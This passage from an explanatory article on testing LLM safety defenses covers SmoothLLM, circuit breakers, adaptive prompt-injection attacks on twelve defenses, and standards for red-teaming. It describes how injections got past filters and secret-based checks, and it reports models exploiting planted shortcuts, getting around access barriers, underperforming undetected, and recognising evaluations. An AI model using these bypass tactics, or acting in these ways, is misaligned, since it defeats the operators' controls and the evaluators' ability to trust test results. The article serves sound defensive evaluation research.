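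But SmoothLLM's guarantee covers only attacks that meet this assumption, whereas the certificate for smoothed image classifiers covers every change up to a given size. An attacker can escape the guarantee by finding a prompt that still works after the edits. If the prompt works on 70% of the edited copies, α is 0.3 and the formula gives the defense a 15% chance of stopping the attack.

*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) found that the assumption "rarely holds in practice". The attack success rate fell gradually as more characters were changed. One curve fitted to GCG's results on Llama 2 put the success rate at 9.7% after ten changed characters and leveled off at 4.3%. The paper proposed a weaker certificate that allows for some attacks still succeeding after the changes. For GCG the difference is minor, because a vote of ten copies fails only about once in 7,000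 prompts when α is 0.9. The larger problem is that both certificates depend on how fragile a particular attack is.

Robey and colleagues tried an adaptive attack. GCG cannot compute gradients through random character changes, so they optimized suffixes against a differentiable stand-in that altered tokens instead of characters, then tested the suffixes on the real system. These suffixes were no stronger than ordinary ones. However, the search never targeted SmoothLLM itself. Optimizing only against a stand-in had also made BPDA useless against PixelDefend.

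Attacks written in fluent language do much better against SmoothLLM. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) tested SmoothLLM as a baseline for a new defense. Each pair of numbers in this table gives the attack success rate without a defense, then with SmoothLLM. The AutoDAN-Turbo attack combines several jailbreak strategies.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | PAIR aimed at SmoothLLM | AutoDAN-Turbo |
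|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 95.2%, 8.6% | 98%, 52% | 60% | 80%, 52% |
| Llama-2-7B | 49.4%, 0.8% | 12%, 6% | 8% | 31%, 24% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.4%, 12.0% | 32%, 24% | 28% | 60%, 53% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | – | 56%, 34% | 40% | 64%, 56% |

Running PAIR directly against the defended system raised its success rate by 2 to 8 percentage points. The PAIR percentages are all even, which suggests a sample of about 50 prompts, so these increases could be due to chance. SmoothLLM offers some protection, but on Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo it barely reduces AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate. *VERA* (2025), which introduced another attack that writes varied prompts, reports a 58.75% success rate against SmoothLLM with ten copies of each prompt.

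In the same retest, a perplexity filter, which rejects prompts that look unlike natural text, was an even clearer example of a defense fitted to one attack. On Vicuna, it stopped all GCG suffixes, which are mostly gibberish, but PAIR still succeeded 96% of the time.

SmoothLLM also made the models less useful. Vicuna's accuracy at following instructions fell from 38.1% to 19.8% in the retest. Robey and colleagues had described a variant that answers the unaltered prompt whenever the vote indicates no harm, and measured no loss of accuracy with it on the same benchmark.

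### Circuit Breakers

Other researchers tried to prevent harmful answers no matter what prompt produced them. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, trained a model on harmful text so that its internal representation of that text no longer resembles the original model's. The training minimizes

$$\max\left(0,\ \cos\left(r_{\text{old}}(x),\, r_{\text{new}}(x)\right)\right)$$

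where *r* is the list of numbers inside the network when it processes the text *x*. The loss is zero once the two lists are at right angles. A second term keeps the representation of ordinary text unchanged. A model that starts on a harmful answer should then lapse into a refusal or nonsense.

Zou and colleagues called the method "attack-agnostic". Across ten tests on Llama-3-8B, it lowered the average attack success rate from 38.1% to 3.8%. One of the ten was an embedding attack, which changes the embedding vectors directly instead of choosing tokens. Gradients work properly in this continuous space, and the attack could change the vectors by any amount. It still succeeded only 9.6% of the time on Llama-3 and 15.7% on Mistral-7B.

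One of the five warning signs from 2018 was an unlimited attack that usually fails. Schwinn and Geisler (2024) recognized this sign the following month in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*. They changed the optimizer to signed gradient steps, like PGD's, and started from a meaningful sentence instead of a row of x's, which raised the success rates to 51.7% and 57.2%. When they also sampled 20 answers during each attack and counted the attack as successful if any answer was harmful, both rates reached 100%.

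Their attack worked just as well on three models without circuit breakers, and only someone who has a model's weights can use it. It showed that the original test was faulty, but not how well circuit breakers resist attacks made of ordinary text.

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports attacks by experienced human testers. Each tester had up to 30 minutes to talk a model into fulfilling a harmful request, and up to three testers worked on the same request. They succeeded on 70.4% of 240 requests to Cygnet, a version of Llama-3 with circuit breakers and further controls. In the original tests of Cygnet, every text-based attack had a 0% success rate. On three other defenses, including the basic circuit breakers, the human testers' success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined.

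The comparison slightly favors the human testers, because they could hold a conversation while the automated attacks could send only one message. More than nine in ten of the successful jailbreaks needed several turns. Still, anyone choosing by automated scores would have picked Cygnet over the basic version, even though the testers found Cygnet easier to break.

### Twelve defenses and an attacker who adapts

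In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published attacks on twelve defenses, including Circuit Breakers. Their automated attacks all repeat a loop of proposing text, scoring the result, and using the best attempts to propose more. In the search attack, one language model rewrites earlier attempts and another grades them from 1 to 10. The grades matter because a result of "failed" alone gives the search no direction, much like a gradient of zero. The reinforcement-learning attack also updates the weights of the model that writes the attempts, and that model is given the methods section of the defense's paper.

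The table gives attack success rates. The earlier figures come from the original papers or from the study's own runs of a fixed attack. In the rows for the four filters, the protected model is Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defense | Type | Earlier figure | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompting | about 1% | over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Prompting | about 1% | over 95% |
| RPO | Prompting | – | 98% |
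| Circuit Breakers | Training | 3.8% | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | – | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Training | 2% | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret | near zero | over 80% |
| MELON | Secret | 23% | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the design |

The prompting defenses add text to the model's input. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Successful injections often got around these defenses by presenting the attacker's task as a step the model had to complete before it could do the user's. Emphasizing the user's request doesn't help if the model treats the attacker's task as part of that request.

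StruQ and Meta-SecAlign train the model to ignore instructions in the data it processes. Most attacks on StruQ imitated messages from the system's operator. The filter defenses are small classifiers that look for malicious text, and many injections passed because they read like routine office notes.

The results for individual models are more mixed than the headline figures. This table covers GPT-5 Mini on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and travel tasks for agents. The search used up to 800 queries for each of 80 scenarios.

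| Defense | Fixed attack | Search attack | User tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 76% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 0% | 69% | 75% |
| PromptGuard | 0% | 75% | 77% |
| Protect AI | 0% | 81% | 42% |
| Model Armor | 0% | 56% | 61% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 49% | 54% |
| MELON | 0% | 71% | 66% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defense. Anyone who added a defense to this model and tested it only with that attack would have reported perfect security, even if the defense did nothing.

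Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defenses offer no improvement over an undefended model. Their result for Gemini 2.5 Pro is consistent with this, since the search succeeded 99% of the time against Spotlighting. On GPT-5 Mini, however, Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate from 75% to 47%, and chance alone is unlikely to explain a drop that large across 80 scenarios. They expect a larger search to reach a high success rate on GPT-5 Mini too, which is plausible but untested.

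### Defenses that depend on a secret

Data Sentinel checks a piece of text by asking a second language model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text. If the model fails, the text has probably hijacked it, and the system flags the text as unsafe. The reinforcement-learning attack got past this check without discovering the key, by finding text that let the second model repeat the key but changed the main model's task, for instance from judging the mood of a message to deciding whether it was spam. The main model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defense.

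MELON runs the agent twice. In the second run, it replaces the user's request with a harmless request to summarize what the tools returned. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the instruction for it must have come from the data, not the user. The check relies on the attacker not knowing about the second request.

When the attacker didn't know the defense's design, the search attack still succeeded in 76% of cases on Llama-3.3-70B, because some injections happened to work only in the first run. An attacker who knew the design could write instructions that applied only during the user's real task, which raised the success rate to 95%. Secrecy therefore lowered the rate by at most 19 points. As with image quilting, it blocked only part of the attack, and anyone could learn the design by reading the paper.

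### People against programs

Nasr and colleagues also ran a public contest with over 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges based on AgentDojo. Participants beat all 40. In 29 scenarios where the search attack was also used, people succeeded in every one and the search attack succeeded in 69%.

The two figures reflect very different amounts of effort. Up to several hundred people tried each scenario, and it counted as broken if any of them succeeded. The search ran only once. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The search did about as well as a strong individual, and the participants as a group did better than both.

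A defense that can be broken may still lower an attacker's success rate per submission. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, MELON lowered the rate from 11.1% to 0.4%, which would help against someone who makes only a couple of attempts. But if every submission had the same independent 0.4% chance, an attacker would have even odds of succeeding at least once after about 170 attempts. On GPT-5 with little reasoning, the rate was slightly higher with MELON than without it.

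### Old mistakes and new ones

Many of these defenses failed in the same ways as the image defenses. StruQ and Meta-SecAlign trained models on a fixed set of simple injections. Nasr and colleagues compare this to single-step adversarial training, which prepared networks for one weak attack. The filters failed as the image detectors did, because an attacker can search for one input that fools both the detector and the model. In this study the attacker also saw the filter's confidence score, which a real service could hide.

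Measuring an attack's success is harder with language models than with image classifiers. A classifier's label can be checked against the correct one, but a judge, usually another language model, has to decide whether an answer is harmful. While attacking StruQ, the reinforcement-learning program raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, which did not show a real weakness, so the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand. Judging can also make a defense look worse than it is. When SmoothLLM changed too many characters, models often replied that the question made no sense, and some judges counted this reply as a jailbreak.

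The other new difficulty is that no public attack on text is as dependable as PGD is on ordinary image classifiers. Most developers of adaptive attacks on language models withhold their code or attacker models for fear of misuse. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that Siren is the only reproducible open-source adaptive attack, and that it rarely succeeds even on the previous generation of models. A team that tests its defense with Siren in good faith will therefore get a result that overstates the defense's robustness.

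### Replies from defenders and newer tests

Some defenders made modest claims despite reporting low attack success rates. *SecAlign* (2024), which introduced the method behind Meta-SecAlign, said that it was not a standalone solution. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes its defense as an initial step and suggests combining it with filters and limits on what an agent may do. It reports a 1.9% success rate for AgentDojo's fixed attacks, compared with 14.7% against the undefended model, and better results than SecAlign under GCG. The GCG result adds little evidence of robustness because GCG is weak on text. The twelve-defense study tried some combinations. Adding PIGuard to Meta-SecAlign reduced the search attack's success rate from 96% to 64%, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 73% to 38%.

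Filters can still block unsophisticated attacks, as Nasr and colleagues acknowledge. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard cut the fixed attack's success rate from 30% to 0%, but here too the share of ordinary tasks completed fell, from 74% to 39%.

More developers now include adaptive attacks when they test their own defenses. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) used six adaptive attacks, three of which train a new attacker for each defended model. On Llama-3.1-8B, every type of defense it compared did worse under adaptive attacks than under fixed ones. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) also trains a separate attacker against each defended model.

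*CoER* (2026), which trains a defender and an attacker against each other, reports the best results. Six attackers succeeded against the resulting model only 0.18% to 0.47% of the time, compared with 15% to 31% against a version that skipped one stage of the defender's training. The attackers could respond to the agent's actions, but their weights were frozen during this comparison. An attacker trained from scratch against the finished model would be a harder test.

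Checks outside the model have held up better so far. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from a model's instructions. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary program code that inspected each answer before the user saw it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This is presumably an easier job than most, because the program can be given the exact secret to look for.

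Controlling an agent's actions is harder. Some systems have the agent fix its plan before it reads any untrusted data, so an injection can't add new steps. Nasr and colleagues left these systems out of their evaluation because their attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios, but they noted that such systems suit only some tasks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) called it unknown whether defenses that check an agent's actions would withstand a strong attacker who knows the rules, and proposed a protocol for testing this.

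The models themselves have improved. By the fall of 2026, injections collected in another public contest worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind then attacked several models with a swarm of AI agents that shared notes and built on each other's best attempts. In each of 100 scenarios, the agents tried to make a model take a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, so the model couldn't resist the attack just by recognizing danger. Even the most robust models remained vulnerable to the strongest version of the attack, and every model became significantly less resistant when the attacking agents were more capable.

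## What adaptive testing requires of red-teaming for large models

Red-teaming is a deliberate search, by people or programs, for inputs that make a system break its rules. Developers red-team large models before release and publish the results in system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and risks. A low attack success rate in a system card, like a high robust accuracy, can mean either that the model resists attacks or that the testers searched badly. Past broken defenses suggest seven requirements that help tell the two apart.

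| Requirement | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| A specific claim and threat model | Testers answer an easier question than the one that matters |
| An attacker who knows the defense | Secrecy looks like robustness |
| A stated budget | Ten attempts stand in for ten thousand |
| A new attack after the last change | The defense stops only the attacks its developers fitted it to |
| Proof that the attack works on an undefended model | A broken attack looks like a strong defense |
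| Human testers | Programs miss attacks that people find |
| A checked grader | Scoring errors look like safety or like danger |

### A precise claim and an informed attacker

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. According to SC Media, participants in a public bug bounty had made about 100,000 attempts to break the model over an estimated 1,000 hours. They found two jailbreaks for particular tasks but no universal jailbreak, a technique that works on a wide variety of harmful requests. Three days after the release, the US government restricted access to the model because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* calls it an alleged narrow jailbreak.

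The bounty result and the government's concern are compatible, because an attacker who wants help with one kind of cyberattack doesn't need a universal jailbreak. The bounty's totals imply an average of 36 seconds per attempt, so many attempts may have been brief or automated.

A useful robustness claim specifies the forbidden behavior, the attacker's access and the system under test. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, the jailbreak results describe the model without the classifiers and other safeguards that protect the product. Testers also need to report results separately for each kind of harm. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker said that jailbreaking one model took about five hours for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests.

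Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies tell human testers about every defense in the system. OpenAI did much of this for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute's testers received prototypes of the safeguards, internal policies on biological misuse and versions of the model with some guardrails removed. OpenAI also switched off individual protections on request, which lets testers check whether each layer works or whether one strong layer is hiding the failure of another.

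### Success as a function of attempts

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a request once may comply the next time. Let *p* be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The chance of at least one success in *N* independent attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

A model that breaks a rule once in 1,000 tries therefore breaks it at least once in 1,000 tries with a probability of 63%.

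A test in which every attack fails rules out less risk than it seems to. If none of *n* attempts succeeds, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate per attempt, *p*, is about 3/*n*. After 1,000 failed attempts, *p* could still be 0.3%, and at that rate another 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. This limit applies only to attempts of the same kind, and an attacker who learns from each refusal could succeed more often.

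As with randomized image defenses, an average success rate can hide large differences, in this case between easy and hard requests. Attacks on each of the three invented models below succeed in an average of 0.1% of attempts. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeed at least once.

| Attempts per request | Every request succeeds 0.1% of the time | One request in ten succeeds 1% of the time, the rest never | One request in a hundred succeeds 10% of the time, the rest never |
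|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% | 1.0% |

For a given average success rate per attempt, repeated attacks succeed most often when the rate is the same for every prompt. A single-attempt test can't distinguish models with the same average, so testers should report how the success rate changes with the number of attempts.

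Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, measured how attack success changed over up to 1,000 attempts on 159 harmful requests. On GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly changes letters and capitalization did worse on the first attempt than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes. The random attack was ahead by 15 attempts, so a tester who compared only single attempts would have picked the attack that was weaker over repeated attempts.

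They also looked for a cheaper way to estimate the curve. The obvious method measures each request's success rate over 100 attempts and applies the formula above. But a request that never succeeded in those 100 attempts gets a rate of zero, so the method assumes it never will. Feng and colleagues instead assumed that the rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If *S*(*n*) is the share of requests that succeed within *n* attempts, this gives, for large *n* and *N*,

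$$1-S(N)\approx\bigl(1-S(n)\bigr)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{a}$$

The exponent *a* depends on how many requests have success rates close to zero. Suppose 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and *a* is 0.4. The remaining 40% shrinks by a factor of 10^0.4, or about 2.5, so the formula predicts 84% success within 1,000 attempts. A larger *a* means faster growth. (Feng and colleagues say the opposite at one point, but their formula shows that this is a slip.)

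The table compares both predictions with the measured results on GPT-4.1-mini. Jailbreak-R1 is a reasoning model trained to rewrite harmful requests.

| Attack | Measured at 1,000 attempts | Predicted with the beta distribution | Predicted by the obvious method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | 75.2% | 74.3% | 63.4% |
| Random letter changes | 92.6% | 89.4% | 77.2% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 99.97% | 99.7% | 97.5% |

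Across all 12 combinations of attack, model and grader, the average error was 1.7 points with the beta distribution and 12.0 points with the obvious method. The obvious method never overestimated the success rate.

Longer extrapolations are riskier. Biroli (2026) found in *Escaping Alignment* that the exponent rises slowly as attempts accumulate, so a forecast with a fixed exponent would eventually underestimate the attacker. Biroli's five-parameter model predicted results at 10,000 attempts from data on 100 or fewer. But these findings may not hold for commercial products, because the evidence comes from five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and mostly from an attack that adds noise to the model's internal input vectors.

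Biroli also distinguishes between attempts that use a new variant of the prompt and attempts that request another answer to the same variant. If a variant has almost no chance of working, sampling more answers to it achieves little. Testers who report 1,000 attempts should therefore say whether they tried 1,000 variants once each or ten variants 100 times each.

Many attack studies judge only the single answer the model produces when it always picks the likeliest next word. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to the prompts generated by existing attacks. With the same total computation, sampling raised attack success rates by up to 37 points and could change which model looked safest.

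### Attacks that take several turns

Attackers can also change their approach after each refusal. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li), a benchmark presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, tested this in 21 scenarios. The attacking model receives the defender's earlier answers, but the defender treats every message as a new conversation. Attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time in the first round and 8.3% to 19.0% within 15 rounds.

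These two results do not show how much of the increase came from adapting, because repetition alone can raise the success rate. Fifteen independent tries with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once 14% of the time. Resubmitting a fixed attack 15 times would measure the effect of repetition. Whatever the cause, a test that stopped after one turn would have missed nearly all the successful attacks.

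The benchmark also shows how a model's average can hide a weakness in one scenario. Attacks succeeded in 8.3% of runs against Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.1% against GPT-5.4, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But in one scenario, they succeeded in 60% of runs against Opus and only 7% against GPT-5.4. An attacker can choose the scenario, so the highest rate matters more than the average.

OpenAI now reports some results over several attempts. It counts GPT-6 Astra as successful at a budget of *n* attacks only if none of them gets unsafe help from the model. In an outside test by the security company Gray Swan, prompt injections succeeded within 15 attempts in an estimated 8.5% of cases against Astra and 27.0% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Those attacks came from a fixed collection of 1,810, so an attacker who adapts to Astra might do better.

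A separate OpenAI result shows why percentages should be reported with the number of attempts. In OpenAI's own prompt injection tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks and the older GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23%. If every attack had the same chance of success, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once after about 18 attempts on GPT-5.6 Sol and about 330 on Astra. This is a large improvement, but a program can make 330 attempts very quickly.

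### New attacks after the last change

Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on July 1 with a new classifier. The classifier blocks the technique that led to the restrictions in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). This is useful evidence that Anthropic fixed a known problem, but much weaker evidence that the classifier blocks techniques nobody had tried when Anthropic built it.

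OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had a similar history, according to an account of its system card by the security company Penligent. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the attacks that the institute reported, but the institute expected more testing to uncover similar ones. If testers keep finding new attacks after each fix, the last test before release should search for more instead of checking that the old ones no longer work.

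OpenAI took a step toward adaptive testing with Astra. Half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker model that was not used in Astra's training. But all the prompts came from attacker models that OpenAI had instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models. Prompts chosen because they beat an old model make a new one look better, even if the two are equally easy to break with fresh attacks. OpenAI acknowledges that this selection lowers the older models' scores. In a separate announcement, OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If that set was built the same way, the selection of prompts explains part of the gap.

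### A standard attack modeled on AutoAttack

Image researchers have AutoAttack, which applies the same sequence of attacks to every classifier. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, propose an equivalent for language models called Indirect Harmfulness Optimization, or IHO. It repeats four steps:

1. An attacker model writes short prompts for each harmful request.
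2. The target system answers them.
3. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1 for harmfulness.
4. Training makes the attacker more likely to write prompts like those that scored high.

IHO needs only the target's answers, so it works on commercial products and on systems with several layers of filters. Limbach and colleagues compared it with earlier attacks on 60 harmful requests, allowing up to 512 answers per request. The table shows the share of requests on which each attack succeeded. "GCG" is a version of the gradient attack from the previous section, and "random edits" resubmits a prompt with small random changes.

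| Target | GCG | Random edits | Best earlier attack | IHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85% | 50% | 92% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with a detector | – | 10% | 38% | 55% |
| Llama-3-8B | 53% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers | 0% | 5% | 32% | 62% |
| The same with a detector | – | 3% | 13% | 35% |

Trying an attack on an undefended model first can rule out an attack that fails there, but success doesn't show that the attack is adequate for testing every defense. In the GCG column, the attack succeeds on 53% of requests to the ordinary Llama model, which proves that its code works. Against circuit breakers GCG scores 0%, but IHO broke the same defended model on 62% of requests, so a tester who relied on GCG alone could wrongly conclude that the protection was near-perfect.

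IHO is not a worst-case attack. The reinforcement-learning attack by Nasr and colleagues succeeded every time against circuit breakers, though its tests used different requests and a different grader from IHO's. Limbach and colleagues call IHO "adapting" rather than "adaptive" because it learns from the target's answers but nobody redesigns it for a particular defense. AutoAttack has the same limitation. A standard attack is best used as a minimum test that makes results comparable. If developers trained their models to resist IHO, it would soon become a poor test.

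Outside testers also need permission. OpenAI suspended the team's account during early experiments, even though it had granted them research access for red-teaming. The team therefore chose GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial model whose provider filters content in undisclosed ways. An IHO attacker trained on a different model succeeded on 92.5% of requests within 128 attempts per request, compared with 22.5% for Jailbreak-R1.

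### People and graders

Human testers are still needed because they find attacks that programs miss, as they did in the public contest that Nasr and colleagues ran. Nasr and colleagues advise researchers to try to break their own defense by hand, since they often know best where it is weak, and to publish the code and an easy way for others to try the defense. Using a varied group of automated attackers also helps find attacks that a single attacker would miss. In the benchmark by Jain and colleagues, three attacker models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone.

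A grader must then decide which answers are harmful, and its mistakes add up over repeated attempts. Suppose it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. Over 512 attempts on the same request, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%, so a perfectly safe model would seem to fail on 40% of requests. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 100, the model would seem to fail on 99% of requests.

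To measure this effect, a member of Limbach's team read a sample of the answers that the automated grader had flagged, without knowing which attack or model had produced them. If a fraction *q* of flagged answers is truly harmful, and the grader flagged *K* answers to a request, the chance that at least one of them is harmful is

$$1-(1-q)^K$$

If each flagged answer has a 30% chance of being a real success (*q* = 0.3), the chance that at least one is real is 30% for one flagged answer and 97% for ten. Averaging this chance over all requests, Limbach and colleagues found that automated graders had overstated attack success by up to 213%, or more than threefold. After the correction, the IHO attack still did better than the attack it builds on. The correction assumes that the grader's errors are independent, so the corrected figure is still too high if the grader makes the same mistake on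 ten similar answers.

Graders can also make a defense look stronger than it is. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that a developer could use the same grader inside the defense and block every answer it flags. The test would then find no harmful answers, however many the grader had missed. So testers should check successful attacks by hand and read some of the answers that the grader passed.

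### Where the comparison with images ends

Rando and colleagues describe several ways in which language models are harder to test than image classifiers.

Researchers have no agreed perturbation budget (ε) for text, so they lack a common standard for comparing defenses. Some successful attacks are also trivial, such as getting a model to repeat harmful text that the attacker supplied. A budget in attempts, hours or dollars can partly replace ε by limiting the attacker's effort, but researchers still have to decide which successes should count.

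Harm is also hard to define. Even a person may need expertise to tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. SecurityWeek reports a dispute over a claimed jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic examined the researcher's examples and concluded that some had not come from Fable 5. It said the rest contained only general information that was already public. Agreeing on a written standard for harm before the test would make such disputes easier to settle.

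A company can update a commercial model or its filters without announcing it, so two teams that test the same product a month apart may be testing different systems. Testers should record the date and version, and developers could keep old versions available to them.

Rando and colleagues suggest that researchers say whether they want to expose a practical danger or advance scientific understanding. A vague definition of harm may be acceptable for exposing a danger if the danger is clear. For advancing scientific understanding, they recommend narrow problems with exact rules, like those in the image tests. They also acknowledge an opposing view that jailbreaks may be a simpler problem, because a model has to avoid certain behavior in every context, whereas an image classifier has to choose the right label for each picture.

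### Unlearning, fine-tuning and honest behavior

Similar tests can also mislead about safety properties other than refusal. Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge from a trained model, such as knowledge about dangerous pathogens. If the model fails a quiz on the subject, the knowledge may be gone, or the model may have only stopped expressing it. A stronger test is to try to recover the knowledge, for example by rephrasing the questions or briefly retraining the model on related material. Nasr and colleagues cite six papers from 2024 as evidence that unlearning methods, like image defenses, have regularly failed against later attacks.

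When developers publish a model's weights, anyone can remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it further. Some researchers try to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. Rando and colleagues note that the attacker doesn't have to preserve the model's other abilities, which makes attacks easier. The attack budget consists of training examples and computation. Testers should vary the training settings, since a single run may fail only because of a bad learning rate. They should also confirm that the same procedure produces the harmful behavior in a model without the safeguard.

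Honest behavior is harder to test, because the tester has to create a situation where a model inclined to misbehave would do so. OpenAI gave its models very difficult hacking exercises and planted a forbidden shortcut in the surrounding test system. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attempt to use the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI says this does not show that Astra would respect every limit, since the test covered only two planted services and one kind of task.

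Another OpenAI test supports that caution. When Astra met barriers such as an "access denied" message during office tasks, it tried to get around them in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A reader who saw only the hacking test's results might have concluded that Astra always respects restrictions.

A model may also behave better when it recognizes a test. According to Forkast, the testing organization Apollo Research found signs in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort that Astra knew it was being evaluated. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

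Testers can check their methods by instructing a model to misbehave and seeing whether they notice. This resembles planting an adversarial example in an image classifier to see whether an attack finds it. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform deliberately in tests and found that it could do so without being detected. This isn't evidence that Astra underperforms without being told to, but it makes a normal score on the same tests weak evidence that the model is trying its best.

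### Worst cases and attacker costs

Nasr and colleagues ask whether a defense can be broken at all, regardless of the effort required. They compare this to cryptography, where breaking a good system takes more computation than anyone has. By that standard, a defense that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours is not secure.

Every current model fails this standard. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports universal jailbreaks in every system the institute tested. Yet the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. A pass-or-fail test would not have shown that improvement, because both models would have failed.

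In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and measured the cost of breaking each in dollars. Breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5 cost less than $300, and $24 was enough in the area where Grok was weakest. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. It says every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack for which a defense exists, so the companies with more vulnerable models could adopt their competitors' defenses.

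Like robust accuracy, these costs can err only by making a model look too robust. The $300 figure is firm because someone carried out the attack for less. The $14,000 figure covers only the attacks FAR.AI tried, and a cheaper one may exist. UK AISI had broken versions of GPT-5.6 before launch, sometimes within hours. The two results don't contradict each other, because OpenAI later fixed the weaknesses those attacks used, and UK AISI may have had better access than FAR.AI. Anyone who quotes a cost should also say who searched for the attack and what they knew.

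Finding an attack can also take far more work than using it. Once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, others can copy it with almost no effort until the developer blocks it. Whether the work required deters someone depends on what they stand to gain. Ten hours of work would stop many curious users but only slightly delay someone prepared to spend months on a weapon.

Developers argue that no single layer of defense has to be perfect. OpenAI combines refusals by the model with classifiers, later review of conversations and action against abusive accounts. But layers don't fail independently when an attacker searches for one prompt that passes them all. If they did, three layers that each let through 10% of attacks would together let through only 0.1%. The IHO results show that a layer's apparent value depends on the attacker. Adding a detector to Qwen2.5-7B cut the success of random edits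 by four-fifths, from 50% to 10%, but cut IHO's success by only a little over a third, from 87% to 55%.

Account bans work differently, because they limit the number of attempts. At the 0.21% success rate from OpenAI's prompt-injection tests, an attacker who is stopped after 20 attempts has about a 4% chance of succeeding, compared with 88% after 1,000. Bans provide this protection if monitoring recognizes failed attacks, and testers should measure how often it does separately.

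An estimate of the resources an attack requires is enough for many everyday decisions, such as whether a filter deters casual misuse, but not when a single successful attack could cause a disaster. In those cases, developers should give skilled testers full knowledge of the defenses and a budget at least as large as a determined attacker's, and publish the success rate they reach with that budget.
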